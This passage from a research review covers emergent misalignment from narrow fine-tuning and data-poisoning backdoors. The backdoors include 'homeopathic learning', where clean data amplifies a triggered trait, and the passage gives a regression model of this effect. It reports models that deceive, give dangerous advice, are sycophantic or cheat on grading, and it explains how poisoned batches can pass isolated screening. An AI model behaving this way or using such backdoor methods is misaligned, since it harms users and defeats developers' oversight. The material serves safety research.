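All four predictions are too high, the power law's by 25 percentage points. Even the best are off by more than four points, while the reported margin on the measured rate is only 0.6 points. This was also an easy forecast, since it extended the range by just a quarter. A formula with a ceiling below 100% might do better, but three measurements are too few to estimate a ceiling reliably.

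Predicting which data will do more damage seems more achievable than predicting how much damage it will do. Wang and colleagues sorted a harmless dataset into five groups by risk score and fine-tuned a model on each. The harmful-response rate fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest, whatever the size of the weight updates. But smaller updates did less damage overall, so a developer can't tell from the score alone whether a given group is safe enough to use.

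*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) states that alignment has no law comparable to the one for pretraining loss. It studies the related question of how the effort needed to make a model safe grows with the model's size. Canale registered the analysis plans in advance, which prevented choosing the formula after seeing the results. For small text classifiers, the computing power needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. The exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, which means that a model ten times larger needs about three times as much computing power.

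Those exponents may be too low for the largest models, because the curve for dispositions got steeper as size increased. Canale also proves that the curve steepens when the total effort is a sum of several power laws, since the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. Fits to small models then underestimate the exponent for large ones. The same would apply to safety loss if different kinds of harmful behaviour returned at different rates.

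## When does fine-tuning change behaviour abruptly or in an unexpected direction?

Most of the formulas so far imply that damage grows smoothly with the amount of bad data. Some fine-tuning results are hard to reconcile with this. Training on a narrow set of flawed examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions, sometimes only after the model has nearly mastered the narrow task. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of bad ones can also make a hidden bad behaviour stronger.

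### Narrow data, broad change

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way.

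The measured size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that in the first report about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions picked to showcase the behaviour, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Emergent misalignment is a change in disposition because it appears across many situations that the training data never covered. It is also different from losing refusals. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests on a standard test after fine-tuning, compared with 99.0% before. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar degree of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Even an accurate formula for lost refusals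 would therefore not measure this kind of damage.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Some models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had very different mixes of these behaviours. A developer with a formula that predicted the overall rate would still not know which behaviours to expect.

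### Which models become misaligned, and when

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated nearly every run with a second random seed. The models completed 240 sentences on subjects such as power, violence and deception. Another language model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The researchers counted a model as emergently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code. This comparison controls for any damage that fine-tuning on code might do in general.

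Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. The table shows every run with a significant effect and the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) before the gap became significant.

| Model | Seed | Final gap in alignment score | Last safe update, out of about 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
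|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. That fits most of the table, but misalignment that appears late in learning the task can still appear early in training, as with DeepSeek-V3.1, which became misaligned after only a fifth of its training.

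The number of insecure examples is a poor predictor of when behaviour changes. DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on about 1,000 of them at its last safe checkpoint, while its base version, which has the same number of weights, had been trained on about 4,600. For Qwen3-235B, changing only the random seed moved the last safe checkpoint from update 12 to update 24.

The size of the gap correlated with model size at 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the sample is small, that the largest models may account for the correlation, and that differences between model families could be confounded with size. They also relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. No model below 200 billion weights was consistently misaligned, but that figure is probably not a general threshold, because Wang and colleagues describe other work in which a 14-billion-weight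 model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on different data.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own second experiment is also evidence against a threshold. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, even the one with 4 billion weights. Misalignment appeared, on average, after only 38.6% of the fall in training loss, and stopping early at 90% or more of the fall never avoided it. This may be partly because bad medical advice overlaps with test questions about harm, so the test partly measured the trained behaviour.

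Early stopping may also hide misalignment in some models. When system prompts told the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be malicious or cued it with insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code. The effect was weaker in DeepSeek-V3.1.

OpenAI's service provided no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers made each weight update much smaller instead. With the same examples, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment gap and kept 97.7% of the coding skill.

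### Is the jump in the model or in the measure?

Some of the abruptness comes from the tests. Schreiber and Goldstein called a checkpoint safe if the gap between the two copies was not statistically significant. A small gap that grew steadily would go undetected until it was large enough to be significant with 720 scored answers.

The usual misalignment rate has a similar weakness. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the judge used only about ten distinct scores, so the rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score. The paper instead uses the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of the same length, averaged over many questions. Like the NLL in many-shot experiments, this margin can change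 long before a misaligned answer appears in a sample.

Wang and colleagues found that a small share of bad training data can change a model internally without visibly changing its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share with bad answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice but only at 75% for code. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero, but a feature of the model's activations that they call the "toxic persona" was already much more active. This feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so it probably helps to cause the behaviour.

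Earlier work also reported a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes around the onset of misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn in Qwen 2.5 14B while training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw one sudden turn, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and they saw none in later rounds.

Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in the training data can look like a sudden recovery. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They tested one model on eight questions, so this doesn't rule out real transitions elsewhere.

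Recovery also depends on how the model is tested. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, which made them look aligned on the standard questions, but the misalignment came back when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code.

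Some evidence suggests that misalignment rises smoothly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. This could explain the late onset without any jump. If each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, much of it will appear after the model's skill at the task has levelled off, because the loss can keep halving long after that point.

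A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations, then tested it with the coding cue. The average misalignment rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code, from 22.3% at a 20% share to 25.0% at 90%. On some questions, though, the rate jumped once the share passed a certain level, and on others it peaked at a middle share and then fell. The researchers trained six models at each of three key shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

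### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced much larger reversals in *Homeopathic Learning*. They gave a set of poisoned examples a shared trigger, such as the user's name, and took the answers from a source associated with some trait. The clean examples were similar but had neither the trigger nor the trait. In several experiments, the poisoned examples had little effect until the researchers added clean ones.

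The main experiment used a harmless trait, answering only in German. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to do this wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that a model can pick up a trait from another copy's output even when the output doesn't display it. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

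The table gives the results of this and three other experiments, always with the trigger present.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour tested | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 archaic bird names | Sounding like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Broadly misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
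| 500 mislabelled images of digits | Misreading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment is the most relevant to safety. Its trigger was an instruction to care only about passing the grading. Training with such an instruction is called inoculation prompting, and developers use it in the hope that the model will tie bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. The 15.7% rate came from a dataset of 970 examples, of which 20%, or about 194, were poisoned. This was more than twice the rate produced by a dataset in which all 970 were poisoned. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near that of the original model. These figures are each run's highest rate during training, so they probably make the effect look somewhat larger than it would at the end.

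Extra training doesn't explain the German result. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as the largest mixture, and it never answered in German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists produced a German-answer rate of at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7% at 30% poisoned and peaked when 35% was poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

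The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. The German responses disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists. In the cheating experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

### A regression model of dilution

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features to data and penalizes large weights. The student model could associate the trait with the task (continuing a list of numbers) or with the trigger (the name). These always occur together in the poisoned data, so the examples alone can't show which one is responsible.

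The model has five inputs. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c. The similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one is q, which runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger are a and c, both measured in examples. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is far more prominent in the prompt than a name is.

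Let T be the share of the trait that the student attributes to the task, L the share it attributes to the trigger, and R the share it fails to fit. The three add up to 1, and the regression chooses them to minimize

n_p R² + (a + q n_c) T² + c L²

Each clean example shows the task without the trait, so it makes blaming the task more costly. At the minimum, each share is inversely proportional to the number in front of its square. Therefore R = cL/n_p and T = cL/(a + q n_c), and since the shares add up to 1,

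L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Ordinary conversations contain no number lists, so anything the student linked to the task does not show up in them. Only L does, when someone mentions the name. The next table uses 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples | L with q = 1 | L with q = 0.1 | L with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
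| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 73% | 49% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

Unrelated data has no effect because its examples never show the task without the trait, so they don't help rule out the task as the cause. In the formula, q n_c is therefore zero however large n_c is. The formula also caps L at 1/(1 + c/n_p), so reaching a given L requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples, the cap is 25%.

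The peak at a mixed share follows from the two fractions in the formula. Suppose the total is N and a share x is poisoned. If a is small enough to ignore, L is largest when

1/x + 1/(q(1 − x))

is smallest. Too few poisoned examples make the first term large, and too few clean ones make the second term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = √q/(1 + √q). This is one half when q is 1 and one third when q is 0.25. Since q can't exceed 1, the best share for the backdoor is never more than half.

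The observed peaks at 30–35% would need a q of about 0.2–0.3, which seems low for clean lists from nearly identical requests. This mismatch may not matter much, because the predicted curve is very flat near its top. With q = 1 and 30,000 examples, L is 81% at a 30% share and 83% at 50%.

### Where the experiments depart from the model

The formula gets the general shapes right but fails in several cases that Clarke and colleagues report. It implies that poisoned examples alone can never have much effect (at most 3% in the table above). Yet without any clean data, Gemma 3 4B began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists, and 200,000 produced it every time.

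In an experiment with a misaligned teacher model, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a misalignment rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave only 26%, even though L should rise when both kinds of data increase. Too much clean data can also weaken the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest German rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The effect faded once updates contained less than one poisoned example on average, and the regression data include no such updates.

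The result also depends on the training method. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with a simpler method of updating the weights. In the bird-name experiment, Qwen3-8B trained with the simpler method picked up some of the persona but showed it about equally with and without the trigger.

Some bad data is effective without clean examples. Clarke and colleagues found no such strengthening with risky financial advice, which made Qwen3-8B misaligned without any clean data. When they added a trigger and clean data, the misalignment mostly disappeared from prompts without the trigger. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on harmful examples with triggers. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time with the trigger and at most 1.0% without it, so models can sometimes learn to tie misalignment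 to a trigger without clean examples for contrast. The regression may therefore apply mainly to weak or ambiguous poison.

The experiments used two small language models and an even smaller image classifier, all trained on constructed data. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, and they checked the effect of extra training only at the two ends of the German curve. Still, the reversal occurred with several kinds of data, and the cheating and image experiments kept the number of updates constant.

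A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it is safe, because the same examples might become harmful when mixed with good data of the same kind. This is compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found. Their fine-tuning data included refusals without the trigger, so it already provided the necessary contrast before they added more ordinary examples.

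### Could a law with more variables work?

These cases rule out a general law based only on the number of bad examples, but a law with more variables could still fit them. In the regression formula, L always rises as poisoned examples are added if the number of clean examples stays fixed. L falls at high poisoned shares only because the total is fixed, so each extra poisoned example replaces a clean one. An apparent reversal on a graph with one variable can therefore be part of a smooth surface with two.

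Training loss could be another useful variable, given the smooth relation that Zhang and colleagues found. When they varied the schedule for the size of the weight updates, no run was much better aligned at a similar or lower loss. Measurements inside the model might also help. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 2.0% of benign ones. But they warn that new training set-ups may require recalibration. A monitor that detects misalignment during training is also easier to build than a formula that predicts it beforehand.

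The harder problem is finding the values of the extra variables in advance. Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration and had no independent measurement of q. If researchers can estimate q only by training on the mixture and observing the result, the formula can explain that result but not predict it. The random seed alone can also shift the onset of misalignment, so even a good law could predict only a range of outcomes.
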